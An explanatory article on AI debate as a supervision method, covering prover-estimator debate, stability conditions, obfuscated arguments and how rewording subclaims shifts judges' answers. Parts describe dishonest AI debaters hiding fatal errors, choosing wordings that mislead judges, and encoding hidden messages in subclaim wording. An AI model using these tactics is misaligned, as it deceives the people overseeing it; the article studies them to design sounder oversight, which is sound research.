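# From stable subclaim probabilities to small changes of wording in AI debate

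## What is an AI debate, and what are subclaim probabilities?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems argue about a claim under fixed rules, called a debate protocol, and a human judge settles a small part of the dispute. The winner earns a reward, and the hope is that training on this reward makes the systems honest. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method because the usual ways of training require a person who can either demonstrate the task or judge the result. A person can demonstrate an easy task, and can still tell a good attempt from a bad one at a harder task, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. But they may be unable to do either for a huge program or a proof thousands of pages long. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but its criticism might be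 wrong, and so might the criticism of that criticism. In a debate, the two systems keep answering each other until they disagree about something a person can check.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither debater goes through all the other relevant factors, such as beaches, temperature and the month. The full case for the right answer is a tree of every point and every reply. This tree is far too big to show to anyone, and the debate follows a single path through it. Whether one path is good evidence about the whole tree depends on their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this claim as an open empirical question.

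Later protocols build the tree explicitly. One debater splits the claim into q smaller claims, called subclaims. A fixed rule, such as "all of them" or "a majority of them", turns answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim. This rule is called the aggregator. The debaters then pick one subclaim and split it, repeating this for d levels until they reach a leaf, which is a claim the judge can answer directly. With nine subclaims per split and five levels, the tree has 59,049 leaves, and the judge reads one. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described the debaters as having the tree in their heads and taking one path down it to something a human can check.

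In a software example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one system submits a large change to a program, and another claims that a function returns a wrong value on a particular input. The first system traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program uses a different version from the one documented. A person can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

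### A flaw that neither debater can find

In the early recursive protocols, the opponent chose which subclaim to contest, which works only if the opponent can tell which one is false. Barnes and Christiano tested the 2018 protocol with human debaters and judges on physics problems, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent found very hard to locate. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

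The standard illustration is about prime numbers. The Miller-Rabin test can quickly tell whether a large number x is prime without finding its factors. Finding the factors is much harder, and nobody has published an efficient method for ordinary computers. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes and a dishonest debater says that x is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters have run the Miller-Rabin test, so both know that one of the ten statements is false, but neither knows which. The opponent has to pick a range roughly at random and will usually land on a true statement. Even a lucky pick only leads to another ten ranges. The opponent could check every range instead, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this would lose the saving that recursion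 was meant to provide.

Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number, as their x. The example still works. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the help of the AI model Claude, but Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, puts RSA-2048 out of reach of classical computers. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes unconfirmed rumours, which circulated at the end of November, of an AI breakthrough in factoring. A real breakthrough would invalidate the example, but the problem would remain. Barnes and Christiano themselves thought the example simplistic, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments with that structure. The dishonest arguments in their physics debates were a more serious problem because they looked just like honest ones. An honest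 argument can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can also claim that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether or not the argument contains a mistake, a judge who checks one step will almost always find that step correct.

### Asking for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the first debater, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true, instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. At the end, the judge decides the leaf claim, which is not split further. Irving and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2018 for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence. Debaters would state their confidence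 in each point, and an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated that confidence.

The prover earns a reward when the estimator makes an error and the prover correctly identifies the error's direction. In each round before the last, the protocol checks for an error by comparing the estimator's probability for the current claim with the value the aggregator computes from the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims. In the last round, it compares the estimator's probability with the judge's answer.

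In the prime number example, the estimator can determine that x is composite, so it gives "x is prime" a probability of 0. For the ten ranges, it assigns probabilities on the basis that exactly one of the ten statements is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. The protocol allows this because it requires probabilities for whole combinations of answers. Each statement on its own then gets 0.9, while all ten together get 0. This agrees with the first estimate, so the prover gains nothing by comparing the two. The prover must instead pick a range and claim that its probability is too high or too low. Suppose it claims "too low", and suppose for simplicity that the truth about that range is revealed immediately. Nine times in ten the statement is true and the prover gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9, so the average gain is zero. The prover can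 do better only if it knows where the factor is. It doesn't, and the same ignorance that used to protect the dishonest debater now keeps it from earning a reward.

Completeness means that an honest debater with a true claim can win, and soundness means that the protocol does not reward false claims. In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover can beat any estimator, however powerful, if it can answer all the subclaims correctly and its way of splitting the claim is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities cannot change the verdict much. Soundness does not require stability. It holds on average over many questions, and the estimator needs computing effort that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call comparable to the prover's. That description fits only when there are few subclaims, because their bound for q subclaims contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q, which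 is about 134 million when q is nine. Where no stable split exists, the protocol rejects true claims but still does not reward false ones.

### The judge as a function on strings

The proofs replace the human judge with an oracle, a function that takes a string and returns yes or no. A string is an exact sequence of characters, so moving a comma produces a different string, for which the oracle may return a different answer.

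Human judges disagree with one another, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models the judge as an oracle that answers yes with some probability. In the paper's example, a debater reviewing studies of caffeine and learning predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear methodological flaw in one study. If the opponent disputes this, raters assess the study, and the debater wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

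J(t) is the probability that a judge drawn at random from the pool answers yes to the text t. If 82 in every 100 judges would say yes, J(t) is 0.82. This describes how the judges answer, and all 82 may be mistaken. The July 2026 version of prover-estimator debate uses a simpler kind of oracle that always gives the same answer to a given string, so J(t) is always 0 or 1 there. The theory treats the oracle's answers at the leaves as correct.

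### Nine studies of a drug

Suppose the claim is that most studies of a certain painkiller find it effective. There are nine studies, and nine subclaims, each stating that one particular study is sound and favourable. Six of the subclaims are true. The aggregator is a majority vote, so five are enough and the claim is true. To keep things small, each subclaim is also a leaf claim, which the judge can answer after reading one study. (This is a cut-down version of an example in Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where two thirds of a drug's literature is favourable.)

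Suppose an honest prover defends the claim, and a dishonest estimator gives it a probability of only 0.3. The estimator must then give the nine subclaims probabilities that fit with 0.3, or the prover will catch the mismatch. Those probabilities must make the vote fail 70% of the time, which requires at least two of the six good studies to drop out each time. Even if the estimator spreads the reduction evenly over the six, it has to lower the probability of at least one by 0.23 or more. The prover picks that study and says "too low". The judge reads the study and answers yes, and the estimator is penalized for an error of at least 0.23.

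In a contrasting case, an argument has nine steps, all true, and its conclusion needs every one, so the aggregator is "all". The dishonest estimator again gives the conclusion 0.3, but now a single failed step would make the conclusion fail. The estimator can therefore spread the 70% chance of failure over nine steps and be wrong by less than 0.08 on each. The prover can still gain from these errors, but much less, and the gain shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. A long mathematical proof has this form. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), an earlier summary of the protocol, Barnes objected that its stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs.

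*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds the difference between the two kinds of argument into the rules. The first debater answers yes or no to every subclaim, and the second may object that the verdict is too sensitive to errors in those answers. If the objection holds, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise the second debater draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the aggregator works, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The protocol's soundness guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average.

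### Changing the words

So far each subclaim has had a probability but no specific wording. In a real debate, someone has to put each subclaim into words. Here is the subclaim about the fourth study, with two rewritten versions.

- Original: "Study 4 was sound and found that the drug reduced pain more than a placebo did."
- First version: "Study 4 was sound and found that a placebo reduced pain less than the drug did."
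- Second version: "Study 4 was sound and found that the drug reduced pain no more than a placebo did."

Both versions are made by text edits, which insert, delete or replace characters or words. The first is also a meaning-preserving edit, because it rearranges half the sentence without changing the conditions under which it is true. The second inserts a two-letter word and turns a favourable study into an unfavourable one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, mention companies and governments that lost millions over errors as small as misplaced commas in contracts and laws.

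The shift is the change in the judges' probability of saying yes when a text t′ replaces a text t, written |J(t) − J(t′)|. With careful judges, the second version should produce a large shift. The first would probably produce hardly any, but that is a guess about people. Some judges may have trouble with a sentence that puts the placebo first, and the definition of a meaning-preserving edit does not rule that out.

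Small shifts in judges' probabilities can matter. Barnes and Christiano expanded one honest argument from the physics debates less than halfway, into around 30 parts, and the largest disagreement over any leaf was roughly 100% against 96%. If a rewording moved the judges by four points, that shift would be as large as the disagreement. The proofs are about small changes in probabilities, but a debater trying to win or an experimenter testing the theory can only change the words. They would need a measure of the difference between two texts such that a small difference always means a small shift in probability.

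## What does the stability condition require, and how small a shift does it allow?

The stability assumption behind the proofs has had three versions since 2023. They differ in which errors count, and so in which arguments are considered stable and how much a judge's answers can shift before the guarantee fails.

### A random judge and the constant K

Brown-Cohen and colleagues stated the 2023 version for doubly-efficient debate. In that protocol the debaters carry out a long computation whose steps include questions to a judge who says yes with some probability, and every answer is an independent draw. Now imagine swapping this judge for another whose probabilities differ from the original's by at most δ on every question. The computation is K-Lipschitz if the probability that it ends in "yes" then changes by less than K × δ, for every input and every possible replacement. (Mathematicians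 call a function Lipschitz when its output never moves by more than a fixed multiple of the movement in its input.)

A computation that runs for T steps always meets the condition with K = T. It includes at most T questions to the judge, and swapping the judge changes each answer with a probability of at most δ, so the probability of a "yes" verdict changes by at most T × δ. But a K that large is useless, because the number of answers the judges have to supply grows with K². Doubly-efficient debate saves work only if K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a computation of a million steps.

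The protocol uses K to set how accurate the first debater's probabilities must be. At each step the first debater states the probability that a judge would say yes, and the debaters draw the answer at random with that probability. Both contribute to the random number, so neither controls the draw. The opponent can halt the debate at any step. Judges then answer that step's question repeatedly, and the first debater loses if the share of yes answers differs from the stated probability by 1/(600K) or more. With K = 1 the tolerance is 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point. In the caffeine example, a debater who predicts that three quarters of raters will find a flaw needs the actual share to fall between 74.83% and 75.17%.

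The protocol's formula requires about 20 million answers from raters to measure a share that precisely for K = 1, and nine times as many for K = 3. Its constants are loose. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper textbook bound, gives the same assurance about the measured share with 3.3 million answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a program for verifying proofs, using different constants, which they advise readers to trust. Whatever the constants, halving the tolerance takes four times as many answers.

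### From conditional to marginal probabilities

Prover-estimator debate needed a new condition because the estimator is an opponent and can make its errors occur together. In the 2023 setting the answers were independent, which limits the damage from errors. For example, suppose six of the nine painkiller studies are favourable and the question is decided by majority vote. If each favourable study independently has a 10% chance of dropping out, the vote fails only when at least two drop out, which happens about 11% of the time. An estimator that coordinates the dropouts can make the vote fail much more often.

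The June 2025 version of the protocol handled this with conditional probabilities. The estimator gives each subclaim, in order, a probability that may depend on the answers to the earlier ones. The splitting is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing all of these conditional probabilities by less than ε, whatever the earlier answers were, changes the probability of a "yes" verdict by less than ρε. The definition required ρ to be below 1, and the main theorem set it to 1/2, so the bound on the error halved at each level up the tree. Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrated this with an estimator who gives each subclaim a 90% probability and should then give the main claim, say, 95%.

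The nine studies pass this test for small errors. If the estimator lowers the probability of every favourable study by 0.03, the vote fails with probability 0.012, which is less than half the error in each study. An argument that needs all nine of its steps does not pass, because lowering the probability of every step by 0.03 makes the conclusion fail with probability 0.24, eight times the error in any one step.

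In a footnote to the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the earlier definition caused an error in their main theorem. The likely cause is the clause "whatever the earlier answers were". Suppose the estimator sorts the six favourable studies into three pairs and has each pair fail together 10% of the time, with no two pairs failing at once. The vote now fails 30% of the time, although each study is wrong only 10% of the time. Some of the conditional probabilities are far off, because once one study in a pair has failed, the estimator gives the other a probability of 0 of being right. The 2025 definition covers only estimators whose conditional errors are all small, so it excludes this one. A bad verdict implies only that some conditional probability is badly off after some run of earlier answers. That run may hardly ever occur, so a prover who needs to point to a large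 error may not encounter one.

The new definition instead uses each subclaim's marginal probability, which is its probability averaged over the answers to all the others. An aggregator is ρ-stable at the true answers if the verdict is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors depend on one another in the estimator's distribution. With the three pairs, subclaim errors of 0.1 produce a verdict error of 0.3, so ρ is at least 3 for the nine studies. The honest prover now computes every subclaim's marginal probability from the estimator's full distribution and picks the subclaim whose marginal is furthest from the truth.

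### Finding ρ with a linear program

An estimator who wants to overturn a verdict has to decide which answers to get wrong together. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if getting exactly those answers wrong would change the verdict. With six favourable studies, any two of them form a sensitive block, because losing two leaves four, one short of a majority. The estimator can divide its errors among many blocks, but each subclaim may be wrong with probability at most ε. Measured in units of ε, its problem is as follows:

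- Give each sensitive block a weight of zero or more.
- For each subclaim, keep the total weight of the blocks that contain it at or below 1.
- Make the total weight of all the blocks as large as possible.

This is a linear program, an optimization problem in which the goal and all the limits are simple sums. Its optimum is called fractional block sensitivity in query complexity, the study of how few questions are enough to settle a problem. The total weight times ε is the probability that the verdict is wrong, provided ε is small enough to keep this product below 1. The optimum is therefore the smallest ρ for which the aggregator is ρ-stable at those answers.

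For the nine studies, giving a weight of 1 to each of the three pairs makes a total of 3. A companion problem, called the dual, can be used to show that no other weighting does better. It gives each subclaim a value of zero or more so that the values in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and it makes the sum of all the values as small as possible. The estimator's total can't exceed the sum of any values that meet this condition, because each unit of block weight uses up subclaims worth at least 1 and the estimator can use up each subclaim only once. Giving 1/2 to each favourable study and 0 to each of the others meets the condition, since every sensitive block contains at least two favourable studies. (A block that also contains an unfavourable study needs even more favourable ones, because getting an unfavourable study wrong adds a vote.) These values add up to 3, so ρ is exactly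 3.

The same calculation gives ρ for other margins:

| Aggregator | True subclaims | Wrong answers needed to change the verdict | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Majority of nine | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Majority of nine | 7 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Majority of nine | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Majority of nine | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| All nine must hold | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The value of ρ depends as much on the margin of the vote as on the voting rule. For a large literature that is two-thirds favourable, Li and colleagues get a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable papers would have to be wrong to remove the majority. With nine studies, six of them favourable, ρ is 3, because the number of wrong studies must be whole and two of the six would have to be wrong. Moving one of those six to the other side raises ρ from 3 to 5.

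Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the sensitivity analysis in a scientific meta-analysis, where researchers drop one study at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. That check would find a problem when five studies are favourable but not when six are, because no single study can overturn a vote of six to three. The linear program also counts errors that occur in pairs or larger groups, so ρ is still 3 with six favourable studies.

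### Why errors never shrink

If an aggregator's verdict can change at all, its ρ is at least 1. Such an aggregator has at least one sensitive block, and the estimator can give that block a weight of 1 and everything else 0, so that the whole block fails together with probability ε. No subclaim is then wrong more often than ε, and the verdict is wrong with probability ε. Some arguments reach this minimum. If the claim is that at least one of the nine studies is favourable, and six are, then all six have to fail together to overturn it, so ρ is 1.

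With marginal probabilities, no argument whose subclaims matter can meet the June 2025 requirement that errors halve at each level. An estimator who believes every subclaim with 90% probability can, without contradiction, give the majority claim as little as 70%, and even the most robust argument guarantees no more than 90%. The 95% in Brown-Cohen and Irving's illustration depended on the limits that conditional probabilities place on linked errors.

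Barnes objected that the 2025 protocol excludes arguments in which errors accumulate. She correctly read its stability definition as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. The July 2026 definition allows any finite ρ, so the protocol no longer excludes a nine-step conjunction, which is 9-stable. However, the work required grows with ρ to the power of the number of levels. A conjunction of q steps has a ρ of q, so the work is proportional to the number of leaves in the whole tree, and for a long proof this kind of debate saves nothing over reading every leaf.

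Barnes had suggested thinking about the resources needed in this way. In the same discussion, she wrote that stability trades off against compactness, and that the important thing is how quickly exploring the tree yields evidence about which debater is dishonest. Irving added that the prover must know the right answers to its subclaims. Otherwise, he pointed out, one could re-encode any problem algebraically so that it had plenty of independent evidence and looked stable. Barnes also doubted that the protocol solved the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments. The new definition quantifies how fragile those arguments are but doesn't make them less fragile.

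### Stability is measured from the truth

ρ-stability limits how far a verdict can move when the subclaims' probabilities move away from the true answers, which are all 0 or 1. It does not limit the difference between two states that are both uncertain. A change of wording usually produces a difference of that sort. If 82% of judges say yes to one version of a true statement and 78% say yes to another, neither number is the true answer.

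The condition cannot be extended to guarantee that a small change in the marginal probabilities means a small change in the verdict in such cases, because away from the truth the marginals do not determine the verdict. Suppose two subclaims each have a probability of 1/2, and the claim is that both are true. If they are either both true or both false, the claim has a probability of 1/2. If exactly one of them is true and nobody knows which, the claim has a probability of 0. The marginals are identical in the two cases but the verdict differs by 1/2, so no constant multiple of the change in the marginals can bound the change in the verdict.

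The same thing happens on a smaller scale near the truth. Suppose each of the six favourable studies is wrong 10% of the time. If the failures come in pairs, as before, the vote fails 30% of the time, but if no two studies ever fail together, it never fails. ρ-stability limits the error to at most 0.3 in both cases but doesn't limit the gap between them any further. The problem disappears at the truth itself, because subclaims that are certainly true or certainly false can be linked in only one way.

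The K-Lipschitz condition of 2023 could compare uncertain judges with each other because it assumed independent answers. Under independence, the probabilities of two subclaims determine the probability that both are true. If each has probability 1/2, for example, the probability of both must be 1/4. An estimator's probabilities in a debate need not satisfy that assumption.

### How errors grow from leaf to claim

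Suppose ρ is 3 at every split and the judge's answer to each leaf is wrong with probability at most ε. Then each claim one level up is wrong with probability at most 3ε. Since these claims are the subclaims of the next level, each claim there is wrong with probability at most 9ε. After d levels the bound is ρ^d × ε. Each step uses only marginal probabilities, so the bound holds even if the errors at different leaves are linked.

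The growth comes from the tree itself, not from a cautious proof. Li and colleagues show that if every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and every leaf asks a different question, the whole tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ^d. In the nine-study vote, overturning a claim requires two of the six favourable answers to be wrong, each of those requires two of six to be wrong at the next level down, and so on. After four levels, 16 wrong leaves can overturn the top claim, out of the 1,296 that support it through favourable answers at every level. The ratio of 1,296 to 16 is 81, or 3^4. An estimator can spread its errors over many such groups of 16, so that no single leaf is wrong more than 1/81 as often as the top claim.

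The table shows how large a shift the condition allows in a judge if the error at the top has to stay below 0.1. The last column gives a standard estimate of how many judgments an experimenter would need for each of two wordings to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size from J = 0.9, at a 5% significance level.

| Levels | Growth of error | Largest leaf error | Judgments per wording |
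|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.033 | 1,450 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.011 | 12,000 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.0037 | 105,000 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.0012 | 930,000 |

With four levels, a shift of about an eighth of a percentage point uses up the whole allowance, and confirming that a rewording stays below that would take close to two million judgments. If all nine subclaims must hold at every split, the allowance after four levels falls to 0.000015, and the experiment would need about six billion judgments per wording.

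A leaf with J = 0.9 exceeds the allowance even without a change of wording. If the leaf is true and one randomly chosen judge decides it, the answer is wrong 10% of the time, about 80 times the permitted error. A majority of nine independent judges, each right 90% of the time, is wrong only 0.09% of the time, and the bound at the top of a four-level tree falls to 0.07. But this still leaves little room for rewording. If rewording the leaves lowered J from 0.90 to 0.86, the nine judges would be wrong 0.41% of the time and the bound would rise to 0.34.

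Prover-estimator debate offsets the growth by scaling its rewards. Each level counts ρ times as much as the level above it, so the estimator loses at the next level what it gains by hiding an inconsistency at this one. These gains and losses keep cancelling until the judge's answer settles the leaf. With a ρ of 3 and four levels, an estimator that gives a true claim a probability of 0 gains 1/243 by denying the prover a small opening reward, then loses 3/243 against an honest prover. Lying therefore leaves the estimator worse off, but only by 2/243, which is under 1% of the reward at stake on the leaf.

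### Choosing the subclaim with the dual solution

In the October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues, the prover's answers must produce the verdict it is defending. The opponent solves the dual problem for those answers, which gives each subclaim a weight. If the weights add up to more than a limit fixed in advance, the answers are too sensitive and the prover loses. Otherwise the debate moves to one subclaim, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. At the leaf, the prover wins if its answer matches the judge's.

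Suppose the limit is 3 and a prover falsely claims that most of the nine studies are favourable, answering yes for six of them. Under the dual prices, each of those six has a 1/6 chance of selection, and the three that the prover has conceded have none. Since the claim is false, at most four studies are favourable, so at least two of the six yes answers are lies. The opponent therefore selects a lie with probability at least 1/3, even without knowing which studies are unfavourable.

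The general proof follows the same steps. The subclaims that the prover has answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the verdict. Every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and all the weights sum to at most ρ, so the opponent picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The prover is then defending a falsehood one level down. After d levels, the chance of catching the prover is at least ρ^(−d).

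For a ρ of 3 and four levels, the chance of catching a lying prover in one run is 1 in 81. Running the debate 242 times would catch the prover at least once with 95% probability, and each run uses one of the tree's 6,561 leaves. When all nine subclaims have to hold, ρ is 9 and the chance per run falls to 1 in 6,561. Reaching 95% would then take nearly 20,000 runs, which is more work than reading the whole tree.

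With the limit at 3, even a prover who truthfully reports five favourable studies out of nine loses immediately, because its ρ is 5. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural when the evidence rests on fuzzy human judgment. Without it, the opponent in their example would have to check all 50 of the favourable papers in a set of 99. Under the restriction, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator's winning strategy can depend on the prover's in complicated ways.

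A related condition is easier to check but less precise. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study protocols with a single prover and no opponent. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the judge's answers change. Here ε is a share of the questions, not a probability of error. A verifier can spot-check a few answers in a robust computation, but must check them all if changing any one could change the output. They suggest making computations robust by asking several people or rephrasing the question, then taking the majority answer.

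Li and colleagues show that this condition amounts to giving every question the same weight. For the nine studies, six of them favourable, changing the verdict requires changing two of the nine answers, so equal weights of 1/2 add up to 4.5. The dual solution lowers the total to 3 by giving the three unfavourable studies zero weight. The two frameworks still differ in scope, because Chen and colleagues fix the whole computation in advance, while a debater in the October protocol builds the tree as the debate proceeds.

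Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on ρ^(−d) by more than a constant factor if the judge is a black box that can only be asked questions. This holds even if the checker sees the entire tree and has an honest opponent as an assistant. If every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and the checker asks m questions, it touches some sensitive block of leaves with a probability of at most m/ρ^d. Changing the judge's answers on that block changes the truth of the top claim, but the checker usually doesn't detect the change. To be right 90% of the time about a four-level tree with a ρ of 3, the checker needs at least 65 questions.

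Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires no longer treating human judgment as a black box. Classical results on interactive proofs get much further by using the code of the computation being verified, but they think it implausible that anyone could read the code behind human judgment.

The lower bound also depends on the judge receiving a different string at every leaf. If every leaf used the same string, one answer would determine the result of the whole tree. But two wordings of the same question count as different strings, and the proof allows the altered judge to answer yes to one and no to the other.

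## Where does wording enter a theory that has no text in it?

The formal model behind these proofs contains no sentences. In the standard example that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give, the debate is about the record of a long computation. A claim at level k is that 2^k consecutive steps of the record are correct. It splits into two smaller claims, one about each half of those steps. A leaf is a set of positions in a proof, so nobody has to choose words for it.

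When the model uses strings, it keeps them fixed. ρ-stability concerns errors in the answers to a given list of subclaims, so ρ depends only on the aggregator and the true answers. ρ gives no information about what happens when someone rewrites a subclaim.

### From text to verdict

A subclaim is true if the facts meet the conditions set by its wording. The judge reads the words and gives an answer, which is usually correct, and the aggregator combines the answers into a verdict. So an edit can affect the verdict only by changing the truth of a subclaim, the judge's answer to it, or the rule that links the subclaims to the claim. The nine painkiller studies, six of them favourable, provide an example of each.

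Inserting "no" before "more than a placebo" makes the subclaim about study 4 false. If the judges call it false, nobody makes an error, but only five true subclaims remain and ρ rises from 3 to 5. The same edit to a second favourable study would leave four true subclaims and overturn the verdict.

Rearranging the sentence so that the placebo comes first doesn't change whether it is true, but may change a judge's answer. Suppose each subclaim misleads 10% of judges in its original wording, and the new wording of study 4 misleads 14%. ρ is still 3, but the worst-case error in the verdict rises from 0.30 to 0.32. This is half the 4-point increase for study 4, because each favourable study has a weight of 1/2 in the dual solution. If every subclaim misled 14% of judges, the worst-case error would be 0.42.

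An edit to the main claim can change the rule. Replacing "most studies" with "at least two thirds of studies" leaves the claim true and does not by itself change the subclaims or anyone's answers. But the claim now needs six favourable studies instead of five, so a single wrong answer overturns it, and ρ doubles from 3 to 6.

### Wording in a run of the protocol

The prover writes the subclaims at the start of a run, and under the theory it can choose any of the equivalent wordings for each one. If each of the nine subclaims has ten equivalent wordings, the same split has a billion versions. These versions are logically equivalent, but the judge may answer them differently. Suppose the judge misreads one wording in ten, independently of the others. A prover that can try ten wordings of a false subclaim then has a 65% chance of finding one that the judge accepts. An honest prover can use the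 same freedom to look for the clearest wording.

The soundness proof deals with part of this problem. It fixes the prover's whole strategy, including its habits of phrasing, before constructing the estimator. The estimator can therefore adapt to subclaims that tend to get a yes because of how the prover phrases them. But the proof treats the judge's answer to a leaf as the truth, so the estimator learns to predict the judge's answers, including the wrong ones.

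The choice of wording can also carry a hidden message. Choosing among ten wordings for each of nine subclaims can encode about 30 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list hiding information in subclaims among the problems they have not solved.

Someone then has to check that the subclaims support the claim. In the October 2026 protocol, if the aggregator rejects a split, the debater who proposed it loses immediately. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify the splits the aggregator accepts, and they allow it to reject correct splits that are hard to verify. This check depends on the wording of the claim and all the subclaims together.

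A small change of wording can make a split invalid while improving its stability. If "found that" becomes "tested whether", the subclaim reads "Study 4 was sound and tested whether the drug reduced pain more than a placebo did." If all nine studies were sound, all nine subclaims are now true, including those about studies that found no benefit. ρ falls from 3 to 1.8, so the argument has improved by the stability criterion. But the subclaims would be true even if no study had favoured the drug, so they don't support the claim. If the judge accepts such a split for a false claim, the opponent has no false subclaim to find, and repeating the debate doesn't help. The guaranteed 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong answer applies only to valid splits.

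Once the prover has chosen a subclaim, the formal protocol copies its exact string into the next round, along with the estimator's probability for it. Debaters writing ordinary text might restate the subclaim instead, perhaps to make it clearer on its own. The probability would then belong to a different sentence. Suppose the correct probability is 0.90 for the original wording and 0.86 for the restatement, and the estimator gets both right. The consistency check would still find a gap of 0.04, and a prover that says "too high" would be rewarded for pointing out an error the estimator didn't make. Exact copying prevents this, but the subclaims may be hard to understand outside the round in which the prover wrote them.

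At the leaf, the prover receives a query for the relevant piece of its proof, "with no other debate context". A prover that knew the path the debate had taken could adapt its answer. In one debate it might take "effective" to mean any reduction in pain, and in another a reduction that patients notice. Without the context, it has to answer the same question in the same way every time, and the soundness proof uses this to conclude that all the prover's leaf answers belong to a single consistent proof. This step requires the same question to have the same wording every time. If the wording depends on the path, the prover can infer the path from it and adapt its answer.

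In the last step, the judge answers the leaf. The oracle treats every string separately, so if a debater rewords the leaf at this step, it becomes a new question.

### The same words in different debates

The sentence "Study 4 was sound and found that the drug reduced pain more than a placebo did" doesn't identify the drug or the list on which the study is number 4. In another debate the same words may be about a different drug, so the sentence can be true in one debate and false in the other. Context can also change a judge's answer without changing whether the sentence is true. For example, a judge may look harder for flaws in study 4 after reading that the researchers who ran it retracted another paper.

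The probability of a yes therefore depends on the text and the context together. Let J(t, c) be the probability that a judge drawn from the pool says yes to text t in context c, which includes earlier claims, the debaters' objections and the instructions to the judge. J(t) is then an abbreviation that makes sense only while c stays fixed. If both the text and the context change, the total shift obeys

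|J(t, c) − J(t′, c′)| ≤ |J(t, c) − J(t′, c)| + |J(t′, c) − J(t′, c′)|.

The first term on the right is the effect of the rewording, and the second is the effect of the new context. A text distance can limit only the first. Two identical texts are at distance zero, so a bounded-shift guarantee would require them to get exactly the same probability. If a sentence gets 82% yes in one debate and 78% in another, no constant L makes the guarantee true.

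One remedy is to put the whole context into the string. The oracle then has a well-defined question to answer, but the judge has much more to read, and any change earlier in the debate counts as an edit to the leaf. The alternative is to make each leaf stand on its own, for example by replacing "the drug" with its name and "study 4" with a full reference. This rewords the subclaim, so someone has to judge whether the longer sentence still means what the subclaim meant in the debate.

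### Can rewordings count as separate evidence?

If one wording might mislead the judge, we can ask the question in several ways and take a vote, as Chen and colleagues suggested for their single-prover protocols. Whether this works depends on how the judge's errors on the different wordings are related.

The June 2025 version of prover-estimator debate used votes to make unstable arguments stable. It required every question u put to the judge to have s supporting questions. The answer to each supporting question must match the truth about u with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n), where n is the length of the input. This must hold whatever the answers to the other supporting questions are, which is called the independence condition. The construction replaces each answer with a majority vote among supporting answers, and repeats the voting at every level of the tree. It adapts a method John von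 Neumann devised in 1956 for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The amount of evidence needed grows quickly. With nine votes at each of four levels, every original question needs 9^4, or 6,561, independent pieces of evidence.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that questioning the judge, however extensively, cannot verify independence. Verifying it takes outside knowledge of how the evidence came about. They also pointed out that safety depends on independence. Voting replaces the original problem with a new one, and soundness protects only the answer to the new one. If the errors are linked, the two problems may have different answers.

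Nine rewordings of a subclaim are different strings, but they fail the independence condition for supporting questions if the judge's errors come from something the rewordings share. For example, a judge who overlooks a flaw in study 4 will probably give the wrong answer to all nine. If eight answers are wrong for that reason, the ninth is almost certainly wrong too.

A forum post of August 2026, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works out how such links affect the vote. Its author does not work on debate and asked specialists to check the reasoning. The main example is a shared blind spot, which makes all the pieces of evidence fail together. If it comes into play 10% of the time, each piece is wrong 10% of the time, as a piece without the blind spot might be, so checking pieces one at a time doesn't reveal the problem. The vote also fails 10% of the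 time, however many pieces are added.

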